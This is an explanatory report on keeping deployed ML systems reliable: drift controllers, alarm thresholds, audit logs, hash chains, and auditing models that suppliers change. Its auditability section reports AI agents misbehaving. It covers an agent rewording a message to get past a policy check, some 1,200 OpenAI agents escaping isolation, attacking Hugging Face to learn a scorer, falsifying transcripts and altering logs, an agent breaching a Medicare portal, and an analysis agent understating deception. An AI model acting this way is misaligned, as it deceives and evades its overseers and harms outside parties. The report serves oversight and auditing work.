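Lamaakal and colleagues compared the controller with five simpler methods on three streams of images. Camelyon17 contains tissue samples from several hospitals, DomainNet contains objects in styles such as sketches and paintings, and the third stream adds artificial drift to small photographs. In the table, a violation is a time step at which the measured error exceeded 20%, and recovery is the number of steps from the start of drift until the error returned to 20% or less. Each cell lists the results for Camelyon17, DomainNet and the artificial stream, in that order.

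| Method | Violations | Steps to recover | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 46 / 63 / 52 | 210 / 260 / 185 | 0.71 / 0.49 / 0.68 |
| Adapt at every step | 3 / 6 / 4 | 74 / 110 / 66 | 0.79 / 0.58 / 0.79 |
| Retrain every 1,200 steps | 9 / 14 / 10 | 96 / 132 / 92 | 0.77 / 0.56 / 0.77 |
| Abstain below 60% confidence | 14 / 27 / 19 | 160 / 205 / 148 | 0.74 / 0.52 / 0.72 |
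| Drift2Act without the bound | 7 / 11 / 8 | 98 / 141 / 84 | 0.78 / 0.57 / 0.78 |
| Drift2Act | 0 / 1 / 0 | 62 / 88 / 58 | 0.81 / 0.61 / 0.82 |

On Camelyon17, the full controller intervened in 10% of the steps that were already safe, compared with 82% for constant adaptation. Replacing the beliefs with a single drift score led to four violations and a recovery time of 90 steps. Another test on product reviews ordered by date gave similar results, with no violations and recovery in 60 steps.

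The reported costs are harder to accept. On Camelyon17, constant adaptation has a total cost of 58 units. At 1 unit a step, that covers only 58 steps, but the stream lasted at least 210, since the alarm-only system took that long to recover on it. The alarm-only system has a reported cost of 3.2 units, although it takes no action and inaction is free. The published totals therefore do not follow from the published unit costs, and the claim that Drift2Act is safe "at moderate cost" is not well supported.

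### Testing the guarantee

The theorem behind the gate states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error over the window stays within the bound at every step. The proof is sound for a uniform random sample, but the gate cannot open under the published settings. With δ = 0.05, the radius is 0.69 for 8 labels, 0.40 for 32 and 0.30 for 64, even before the controller divides δ among the time steps. By the thousandth step, that division raises the radius for 64 labels to 0.45. All of these exceed the limit of 0.20, so even a model that made no errors would fail, and it would need at least 173 labels in the sample to pass. Either the experiments used larger samples than the paper describes or they used a different bound, so the results do not test the guarantee as written.

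An office can meet the condition of random sampling, but only if it doesn't favour the most doubtful claims when choosing which to check. Those claims have a 30% error rate at launch, so an estimate based on them would shut the gate on a healthy model. Lamaakal and colleagues suggest reserving a small share of the labels for random checks and using the rest for diagnosis, but the smaller random sample would make the radius even wider.

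Late labels cause a more serious problem. Lamaakal and colleagues argue that delay makes the gate more cautious, because fewer labels have arrived and the radius is wider. But their algorithm moves the whole window back by the length of the delay, so the sample stays full and the bound describes the past. If labels took six weeks in the benefits office, then for six weeks after the reform the bound would be valid for claims from before it but would not cover new ones.

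The window also mixes old and new conditions. If the office averages over four weeks, the measured error rate is 7.25% one week after the reform and 9.75% after three. It passes 10% only in the fourth week, when no old claims remain. A shorter window shows the change sooner but contains fewer labels. After retraining, the algorithm can also score the new model on labelled cases that model was just trained on, which makes the error look lower than it will be on new cases.

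The average error rate can meet the limit while one group's error rate exceeds it. On DomainNet, Drift2Act violated the 20% limit only once, although the error rate in the worst group rose to 39%. The same happened to the benefits office's seasonal farm workers after the change in income reporting. The theorem allows a separate bound for each group, but each bound needs its own labels. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 940 labels to show that a group's true error rate is below 10% when its observed rate is 6%, and only 500 farm workers apply each week.

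Finally, Lamaakal and colleagues assume in their guarantee that the fallback is safe. They count errors only among the cases the model still decides, and they do not report how many cases the controller sends to the fallback by abstaining. By that measure, an office that stopped its model would have no violations while 9,500 people waited. They acknowledge that abstention can increase the staff's workload and may send some groups' cases to the fallback more often than others'.

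### A controller that looks at the inputs first

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, study a slower process, in which a lender reviews its model once a year. They used 1.35 million loans issued from 2007 to 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. They trained a model on loans from before 2010 and tested it on the loans from each year from 2010 to 2018.

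The policy first measures how far borrowers' characteristics have shifted from those of recent years. If the shift is small, the policy does nothing. If the shift is moderate, it recalibrates the model, but only when the calibration error is high. If the shift is large, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it when calibration or ranking has become poor. Recalibrating costs 1 unit and retraining costs 5.

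Rahman and Tabassum measure ranking by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random defaulter a higher predicted risk than a random borrower who repaid. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Volatility is the average absolute yearly change in AUC plus the average absolute yearly change in calibration error.

| Policy | Average AUC | Calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
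| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Update when drift triggers it | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, which comes to 7 units. The total of 12 is right only if it includes the initial training, which the totals for the first two policies leave out. Even so, the triggered policy used 73% fewer units than yearly retraining and kept more than half of yearly retraining's gain in AUC. Yearly recalibration reduced the average calibration error but made performance less steady, probably because each new correction partly fitted the noise in a single year's data.

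The claim that the triggered policy is the most stable is weaker. Rahman and Tabassum chose its thresholds by trying 23 policies on the same nine years and taking the one with the lowest volatility within a cost limit. Its volatility is 0.002 lower than that of yearly retraining, but the uncertainty intervals overlap almost entirely (0.026 to 0.069 and 0.028 to 0.066). The intervals are also doubtful, because resampling the years puts distant ones next to each other and exaggerates the changes between them. The figure for the policy that never updates falls outside its own interval. Low volatility is also a limited goal, since a model that performs equally badly every year has zero volatility.

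After the benefits reform, Rahman and Tabassum's policy would leave the old model running indefinitely, because it does nothing when the inputs have not shifted, even if labels show that accuracy has collapsed. Drift2Act bases its gate on labels and would eventually close it. However, Rahman and Tabassum tested their policy on real changes over a decade of lending, whereas Lamaakal and colleagues mostly introduced the drift in their image streams themselves.

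### The cost of late labels

After the reform, the benefits model wrongly refuses 140 more people a week than before. If staff need six weeks to establish the right answer on a claim, the office has made 840 additional wrongful refusals and 2,160 additional wrongful payments by the time the first post-reform label arrives. If the office then averages over four weeks of labels, the measured error rate first exceeds 10% ten weeks after the reform, by which time the office has made 1,400 additional wrongful refusals.

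Drift2Act also recovered more slowly when labels were delayed, though the effect was less severe. On Camelyon17, it recovered in 54 steps with immediate labels, 62 with a delay of 50 steps and 78 with a delay of 100. Rahman and Tabassum avoid the problem by assuming that every outcome is known at the end of the year. But a borrower may default two years after taking out a loan, so a lender could not have followed their policy on that timetable.

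Statistical methods can only partly make up for missing labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) proposes a test for rising error that uses only unlabelled data. Zhang and colleagues object that such tests depend on hard-to-check assumptions about calibration. In their image experiment, a label-free monitor never raised an alarm. The office would do better to have staff settle a small random sample of claims in the same week, even if that means telephoning claimants for missing documents. It also knows the date of the reform in advance, so it can schedule a check for that week without waiting for a monitor.

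### Setting thresholds from costs

The usual 5% level has no special connection with benefit claims. A better threshold depends on the harm of a false alarm, F, and the harm of missing a real drift for another week, M. If p is the probability that the model has drifted, acting is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

This is the same as p > F/(F + M). Suppose an alarm makes staff postpone other work to look for a fault. If there is no fault, the postponed work leaves 20 wrongful refusals uncorrected. If there is one, they find and repair it, which prevents 140 additional wrongful refusals over a week. The office should investigate once p exceeds 20/160, or 12.5%, long before it is sure that there is a fault.

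The labels determine p. Suppose staff check 500 random claims a week and find k errors, and consider only error rates of 6% and 11%. Bayes' rule gives

odds of drift after the check = odds before × (0.11/0.06)^k × (0.89/0.94)^(500 − k)

If drift of this kind happens in about one week in 50, the odds before the check are 1 to 49. With 44 errors the probability of drift is about 10%, and with 45 it is about 18%, so the office should investigate at 45. The expected harm per week, counted in wrongful refusals, confirms this:

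| Investigate at | False alarms at a 6% error rate | Missed weeks at an 11% error rate | Expected harm per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 errors | 4% | 1% | 0.83 |
| 45 errors | 0.5% | 6% | 0.27 |
| 50 errors | 0.03% | 22% | 0.62 |

The threshold should be lower when there is another reason to expect drift. In the week after a reform that has an even chance of affecting the model, the office should investigate at 39 errors. The threshold should also be lower for cheaper responses. If having an official check the regulations and data feeds costs only as much as one wrongful refusal, 40 errors justify the check even in an ordinary week.

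Some responses fail this test at any threshold because they do more harm than the drift. A full stop for a week prevents 240 wrongful refusals but makes about 7,010 eligible people wait. Leaving wrongful payments aside, the stop is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal is more than about 29 times as bad as a week's wait. More evidence of drift does not change that comparison, although a larger drift would.

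These thresholds depend on the size of drift the office expects. The change that affected farm workers raises the overall error rate to 8%, and a threshold of 45 errors would miss it in about three weeks out of four. Carrying the odds forward from week to week helps detect small, persistent changes, provided the office also compares error rates of 6% and 8%. Data cannot determine how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal, so whoever is accountable for the benefit has to choose that figure before the first alarm.

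## Auditability: reconstructing what a system did

A year after the eligibility reform, a court asks the benefits office which claims its model refused under the repealed rules, and who knew about it. By then the office has retrained the model, two caseworkers have left and the tax authority has corrected its income data, so the office can answer only from what it recorded at the time.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no AI agent can be accountable unless it is auditable. The paper defines an agent as accountable if an auditor can establish whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible if it did not.

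To be auditable, an office must be able to show what its model did with a particular claim, such as one decided on 8 April. Transparency, explanation and monitoring don't guarantee this. An office is transparent if it publishes the fact that a model decides claims and describes how the model works. It gives an explanation if it tells a claimant that her savings were too high, and it monitors the model if it tracks the weekly error rate.

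Legibility is a separate property, meaning that people can understand a record. If the office stored every multiplication behind a refusal, an engineer could check all the arithmetic, but nobody could tell from it which fact about the claimant had mattered.

### The record of one decision

Take the mother whom the model refused because her savings lay between the old ceiling and the new one. To reconstruct that refusal, an auditor needs a record like this:

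| What the office keeps | Entry for her claim | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input as received | Scanned form: two children, savings of €14,000 | Whether the model had the right facts |
| Data sources | Income from the tax authority, fetched on 8 April at 09:12 | Where a wrong figure came from |
| Versions | Model 3.2, settings of 1 February, regulations in force on 8 April | Whether the model applied repealed rules |
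| Threshold | Claims below 70% confidence go to staff | Why no caseworker saw the claim |
| Output and confidence | Refuse, 99% | What the model decided before any correction |
| Drift status | Last random check on 27 March: 29 errors in 500, no alarm | What the operator knew that day |
| Human actions | None | Whether anyone reviewed the refusal |
| Final effect | Refusal letter posted on 9 April, no payment | What the office has to reverse |

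Adding entries to a log does not make up for a missing field. In Nian and colleagues' scheme, checking a rule against a record has three possible results: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is not enough to tell. They prove, in what they admit is not a deep theorem, that if no relevant entry contains a field the rule depends on, the record is never enough to tell, however long the log. Suppose a caseworker must confirm every refusal of a parent before the letter goes out. If the log shows that she confirmed but not when, an auditor cannot tell whether the rule was followed for any of the refusals.

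An empty field causes a similar problem, because it could mean that nobody reviewed the claim or that nobody logged the review. The office should therefore write "none" when there was no review.

An AI agent needs a fuller record because actions that look harmless individually may be harmful as a sequence. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent sends an email that a human approved. The log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version and that the agent reworded it and tried again. Without a record of those steps, an auditor cannot tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the policy.

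Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose eight fields for each action:

- the action the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources and the environment the agent was using
- the versions of the software
- who delegated the task, and with what authority

Recording the proposal separately from the command that ran lets an auditor see whether anything changed between the two. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models and because suppliers may forbid customers to log it.

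### Reading a log and replaying a decision

An auditor can read a log to see what the office recorded. The auditor can then replay a decision by running the same model version on the same input and comparing the result with the record. Replay can also be used to answer questions that nobody thought of at the time. For example, the auditor could lower the savings figure in the mother's claim step by step until the model grants it. If the result changes exactly at the old ceiling, the model was still applying the repealed rule.

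The benefits model computes a fixed function, so it should give the same answer every time for the same input. A language model usually picks each word at random from a distribution, so the same letter can produce different summaries. Saving the random seed helps but may not be enough, because hardware that works in parallel can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. Such a difference can change which word the model picks when the choice is close, and the rest of the text then diverges.

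In that case the auditor can replay the decision many times. If the model refuses the claim in 97 runs out of 100, the recorded refusal is plausible. If it never refuses the claim, the record is probably wrong or incomplete.

Outside services also complicate replay. The tax authority's database will return today's income figure, so the office has to store the answer it received in April. Replay can become impossible once a model is retired. An office that rents its model has no copy, so when the supplier withdraws the version, only the log is left. Even a perfect replay shows only that the record matches the model's behaviour, not that the decision was right. A model that applies repealed rules will repeat the same wrongful refusal each time.

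### A chain of hashes

The organisation that runs a system usually also holds its log, and may have reasons to change it. A hash function H makes changes easier to detect. It turns a record of any length into a short value, the hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and a changed record almost certainly gives a different one. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before:

h(t) = H(h(t−1), record(t))

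Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256 bits, but a toy function is enough to show the principle. Each record is a weekly award in euros, with 0 for a refusal. Let H return the remainder when 7 × h(t−1) + record(t) is divided by 101, with h(0) = 1. The first claim is awarded €120, so h(1) is the remainder when 7 × 1 + 120 = 127 is divided by 101, which is 26.

| Claim | Original record | Original hash | Altered record | Recalculated hash |
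|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 26 | 120 | 26 |
| 2 | 0 | 81 | 95 | 75 |
| 3 | 85 | 46 | 85 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 79 | 60 | 88 |

Suppose an official wants to hide a wrongful refusal and changes the second record from 0 to 95. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 75 for the second hash, but the log contains 81. If the official also replaces the 81 with 75, the mismatch moves to the third claim, where the hash should now be 4 but the log contains 46. To remove every mismatch, the official must recalculate the rest of the chain, which changes the last hash from 79 to 88.

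The toy function makes tampering easy to hide, because changing the 0 to 101 would leave every hash unchanged. Nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash.

### What the chain leaves open

An official who controls the whole log can recalculate the chain in moments, and the result will look consistent. He can also delete the last two claims, 3 and 4, and the first two will still form a valid chain ending in 81.

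A chain also cannot prove that a record was true when the office wrote it. If a scanner reads €14,000 as €41,000, the chain preserves the wrong figure. A claim that never reaches the logging software leaves no gap in the chain. Counting can expose some omissions. If the post office bills for 2,000 refusal letters in a week and the log contains 1,990 refusals, ten refusals are missing from the log.

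Outside anchoring protects the log against rewriting and cutting. The office regularly gives its latest hash to someone it does not control, such as the national audit office, or prints it in the official gazette. If Friday's gazette contains 79, neither the altered chain nor the shortened one will match it. Records written since Friday remain unprotected, so more frequent anchoring leaves less of the log exposed.

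Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor their logs on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. Their recorder collects 100 actions at a time and builds a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs until one value is left. Publishing this value, chained to that of the previous batch, commits the operator to all 100 actions. Proving that one action belongs to the batch takes about seven hashes. The recorder encrypts the contents separately, so an operator can show an auditor three actions out of a thousand without revealing the rest, which limits the loss of privacy from keeping logs.

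A blockchain is useful mainly when two organisations are in dispute and have not agreed on anyone to hold the evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an independent timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have agreed on one beforehand. A benefits office with a national auditor is in that position.

### Tests and overhead

To test the recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated actions at ten positions. The hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it, was enough to detect edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees detected those changes. When they created a second, internally consistent version of the log, only anchoring detected it.

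Recording an action took a median of 47.6 microseconds, about 27 more than the 20.3 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe the full 48 microseconds as added delay, which overstates the increase over plain logging. At the fees they assumed, anchoring 100,000 actions would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main one. At the lower price, the benefits office could anchor a week's 10,000 decisions for 23 cents.

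Nian and colleagues describe a checkpoint that sits between an agent and its tools. It compares each call with a set of rules, can hold the call until a person approves it, and writes a signed, chained record. The whole check, including a trip across the network, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. The checkpoint stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records identified the component that carried out an action but not the full chain of agents that had requested it.

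One method for cases where the log is missing gives each agent a faint statistical signature in its choice of words. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harsher test that removed every agent's identity, that share fell to between 22% and 24%, so the method cannot replace a log.

Either delay is negligible for an agent whose model takes seconds to choose its next step. There is less evidence that the logs would support a real investigation. Besides simulations, Bindschaedler and colleagues used only 38 actions from real coding agents, and they compared their recorder with plain logging, not with a mature audit system. Nian and colleagues relied on their own tools and did not fully audit any one system. They also cite 617 security weaknesses in six open-source agent projects, but insecure code is only indirect evidence that a project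 would be hard to audit.

### Article 12 and the logging standards

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the organisation using the system. For remote biometric identification, the article sets out minimum contents, including the period of each use and the people who verified the result, but it has no such list for a benefits model.

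As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, Article 12 does not require logs to be cryptographically tamper-evident either. A database that an administrator can edit could therefore satisfy it. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and user organisations to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If no other law set a longer period, the office could lawfully have deleted the evidence by the time the court asks about the reform a year later.

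Technical standards do not yet fill these gaps. Many developers trace their software with OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording what a program does. These traces help a cooperative operator find faults, but the operator can usually change the logs that store them. A draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, defines a hash-chained format for agent logs with optional signatures. The draft is not binding, and Bindschaedler and colleagues note that it includes no evaluation.

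### Reconstructing the conduct of 1,200 agents

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an unusually large test of reconstruction. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what its agents had done between 7 and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

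The investigators had those messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They concluded from these that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. A record limited to Bindschaedler and colleagues' eight fields would have shown what the agents did but much less about why they did it.

About 7% of the transcripts contained small false entries that agents had produced on purpose. A hash chain would have preserved these entries, because they were already false when they reached the log. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, adds that agents changed some action logs they could reach. The investigators did not see them alter the source of the transcripts. Keeping the main record out of the agents' reach therefore seems to have mattered more than any later check on it.

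Reading the transcripts was harder than obtaining them. They were so long that the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript. Readers quote more of the full report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One analysis agent described a deceptive act so mildly that its account was substantially misleading. The investigators mostly used a model that had played a minor part in the incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so the investigators could not query it or replay its decisions.

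OpenAI also set the dates and the questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. The agreement did not cover how well OpenAI had handled the incident.

According to OpenAI's technical report, people had seen parts of the evidence earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the same kind of activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. The responders took the server offline and preserved its storage. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July.

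The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, after another internal alert. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

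### The Medicare portal

Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent broke into the Australian government's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents that a minister released to parliament. The agent was researching medical spending when it broke in early on 19 June in Australia, still 18 June in the United States. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

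OpenAI's security staff had documented the access by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later. They found it when they reviewed past runs after the Hugging Face incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The agency's staff found the message the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agency a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

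OpenAI must have had usable records of the run from the start, since the August review found the access. But that review covered billions of runs, and apparently nobody had recognised this one as a breach before then. Services Australia could not read OpenAI's records and had no reason to ask for them. Services Australia's own systems had not detected the access either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

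The delays arose because nobody read the records early and because four weeks passed between finding the access and reporting it. A hash chain would not have shortened them. Retention did matter, because if OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the review would have come too late. An office that wants to avoid such delays has to assign somebody to read a sample of its records every week and set a deadline for telling the people affected.

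## Whether audit evidence survives a change of model

When the benefits model launched, an auditor could check a random sample of its decisions and report an error rate of about 6%. That rate applies to one version of the model, used on one month's claims under the rules then in force. If the office keeps that version after the eligibility reform, the audit still covers the model in use, but the reported error rate is no longer correct. If the office updates the model, nobody has audited the version now deciding claims.

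An office that rents its model may not get to choose, because the supplier can change the model whenever it likes.

### Repeating an audit a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same audit of rented language models three times over 13 months. In an invented venture-capital task, a model reads a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decides whether to invest and how much, in euros. The profiles vary the founder's gender, origin and university, which is either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or less prestigious (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

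Facchini tested four models on 14 September 2025 and six on 14 September 2026. Another round five weeks later used six models and six different pitches, bringing the total to 248,400 calls. The models came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral and Anthropic.

Only one of the first four models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name a year later. Given byte-identical prompts, it gave graduates of elite universities an average of €16,950 more than other founders in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. Facchini mainly reports such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. On that scale, the elite premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. An advantage for founders with French names disappeared, and the penalties for having attended a Chinese or British university shrank by 60% and 79% respectively. Five weeks later, the elite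 premium was 0.38.

The statistical evidence for this change is weaker than it may seem, because the 5,400 calls in each run involve only 36 founder names. When Facchini treats the name as the unit of analysis, a joint test of nine effects shows a difference between the years (p = 0.005), but no single effect is statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The joint test also relies on a standard approximation that can produce too many false positives with so few names. The overall pattern probably changed, but the study can't establish which biases did.

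The successors of the four original models all favoured elite graduates too, to different degrees:

| Supplier | Elite gap in euros, original → successor | Cohen's d, original → successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12,966 → 24,987 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
| Google | 32,141 → 21,051 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| DeepSeek | 31,421 → 75,055 | 0.24 → 0.77 |
| Mistral | 24,084 → 19,691 | 0.23 → 0.51 |

For two suppliers, whether the bias grew depends on the measure. OpenAI's gap nearly doubled in euros, but d fell slightly because the new model's amounts vary more. Mistral's gap shrank in euros, but d more than doubled because the new model's amounts vary less.

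Between the original DeepSeek model and its successor, bias grew in the choice of whom to fund and shrank in the amounts awarded. Elite founders' advantage in funding rate rose from 7 to 33 percentage points, while the elite gap in amounts among funded founders fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who kept measuring only those amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by about two thirds.

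The direction of the bias was more stable than its size. Elite founders received more in all 16 runs with the original pitch. Across the six pitches of October 2026, the premium was statistically significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How much notice suppliers gave

Facchini also examined the documentation and contracts of the five suppliers and of Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models.

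| Company | Notice it says it gives before retiring a generally available model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Google | None stated | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Published only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Has not retired the model in the study |

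OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for GPT-4.1. None of the contracts promised a stable model, and the notice periods appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time.

Some changes came without a retirement. On 8 October 2026, Google wrote in its changelog that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the old name still worked. A provider can also keep the model and deliver it differently, for example with a new safety filter. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output, but it gives no dates. Either kind of change could explain the GPT-4.1 results, and Facchini could not tell which had occurred.

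### Properties of one model and of a class

Facchini distinguishes properties of one model from those that a whole class of models shares, perhaps because they learned from similar data. The preference for elite graduates seems to be common to the class, with a size and form specific to each model. Evidence about the class can therefore remain valid after any one model is replaced.

At the benefits office, any model trained only on decisions made before the reform will apply the old savings ceiling, whoever built it. That finding will hold for every replacement until the training data include decisions made under the new rules. The 6% error rate applies only to one version of the model and one population of claimants.

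Evidence about a class of models is better for warning about a new model than for clearing it. If an auditor tests ten models drawn independently from the class and finds the same fault in all of them, the next one has at least a 74% chance of having the fault, with 95% confidence, which is ample reason to look for it. If all ten pass, the same calculation leaves up to a 26% chance that the next one fails, and few offices would approve an unseen model at that risk. These figures are rough, because models from one supplier are not independent draws.

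The study is a single-author preprint on one task, and Facchini developed the theory after collecting the first two rounds of data. The 2025 data do not show which model produced each response. Except for OpenAI's, the successor models were run a year after the originals, so differences between the two could partly reflect the passage of time. Facchini also discloses that AI tools drafted substantial parts of the text and helped classify the suppliers' documents, which no second person classified independently.

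The lack of repeated runs is a larger problem. In five weeks, the elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 though the model's name stayed the same, a larger change than GPT-4.1 showed in a year. Facchini repeated each model only once, so the rise may reflect a change by the provider or ordinary variation between runs. If ordinary variation is that large, a single run doesn't describe a model precisely. The retirement dates and notice periods, which don't depend on any of these statistics, are the firmest part of the study.

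### Freezing, retraining or learning continuously

Under drift, freezing a model can't keep an audit's finding about its accuracy valid. Facchini therefore claims too much in saying that the classic audit still applies if an organisation hosts the model itself, since nobody else can change it.

The benefits office has three alternatives to freezing. In the table, the reform comes at a random point in the year, and the office needs two weeks to detect the problem and eight to retrain.

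| Policy | Errors after the reform | Rollback | The last audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model | 500 extra a week, indefinitely | No newer version to undo | Covers the right model but gives an outdated error rate |
| Retrain once a year | About 13,000 extra before the next retraining | To last year's version, which applies the old rules | Lapses on a known date |
| Retrain on a trigger | About 5,000 extra | To the version that set off the alarm | Lapses at short notice |
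| Learn continuously | Fall gradually, starting with the first corrected claims | Only to copies the office has saved | Lapses at the first update |

The yearly figure is optimistic. If the reform comes four weeks before the retraining date, only a thirteenth of the past year's decisions follow the new rules, and the retrained model may still mostly apply the old ones.

In *Evolvability of Machine Learning-based Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and Raibulet compare such policies for updating models. Continuous learning suits gradual drift but adapts slowly to abrupt changes, and the model may forget what it learned before. Retraining on recent data handles abrupt changes better but is less effective when old conditions return. For recurring drift, they suggest storing earlier models and reusing them when their conditions return, which might help with seasonal work in the office. Triggered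 retraining can respond well to a severe, abrupt change if the timing is right, but a false alarm may take a good model out of service. They based the comparison on earlier research and had not yet tested it in industry.

Triggered retraining looks best for the benefits office, because reforms are abrupt and the legislature announces their dates. Rolling back would still be useful if the retraining went wrong.

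Continuous learning is the hardest policy to audit. Each week, staff could score the current version on their 500 reviewed claims before training it on them. This would produce a weekly error rate, but always for a version the office was about to replace. It would also use all the review time. An auditor would do better to examine the procedure that produces the updates.

### Approving changes in advance

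US medical device regulation already allows something similar. A manufacturer normally needs new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets it get permission in advance for specified changes. Congress added this option to the law in December 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans for AI devices.

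The FDA recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned changes and the performance the device should have afterwards
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each change, with pass marks fixed beforehand
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

A plan may cover changes that people make and changes that software makes automatically. Significant changes outside the plan still need a new application.

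A plan for the benefits office might let staff retrain the model whenever the legislature changes the savings ceiling, provided the new version is wrong on no more than 7% of 1,000 newly reviewed claims. The plan would cover only part of the reform. The reform also counts a partner's earnings, which the model has never used, and probably nobody would have specified that change before launch. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on European law, similarly objects that manufacturers of innovative devices often can't foresee the changes they will need. Manufacturers can't solve this by listing every change they can imagine, either. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for devices in general asks for only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

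The FDA's non-binding AI guidance has been final since December 2024, and the current edition dates from August 2025. Its guidance for devices in general was still a draft in May 2026. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception. A provider does not need another conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) for a change it defined during the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

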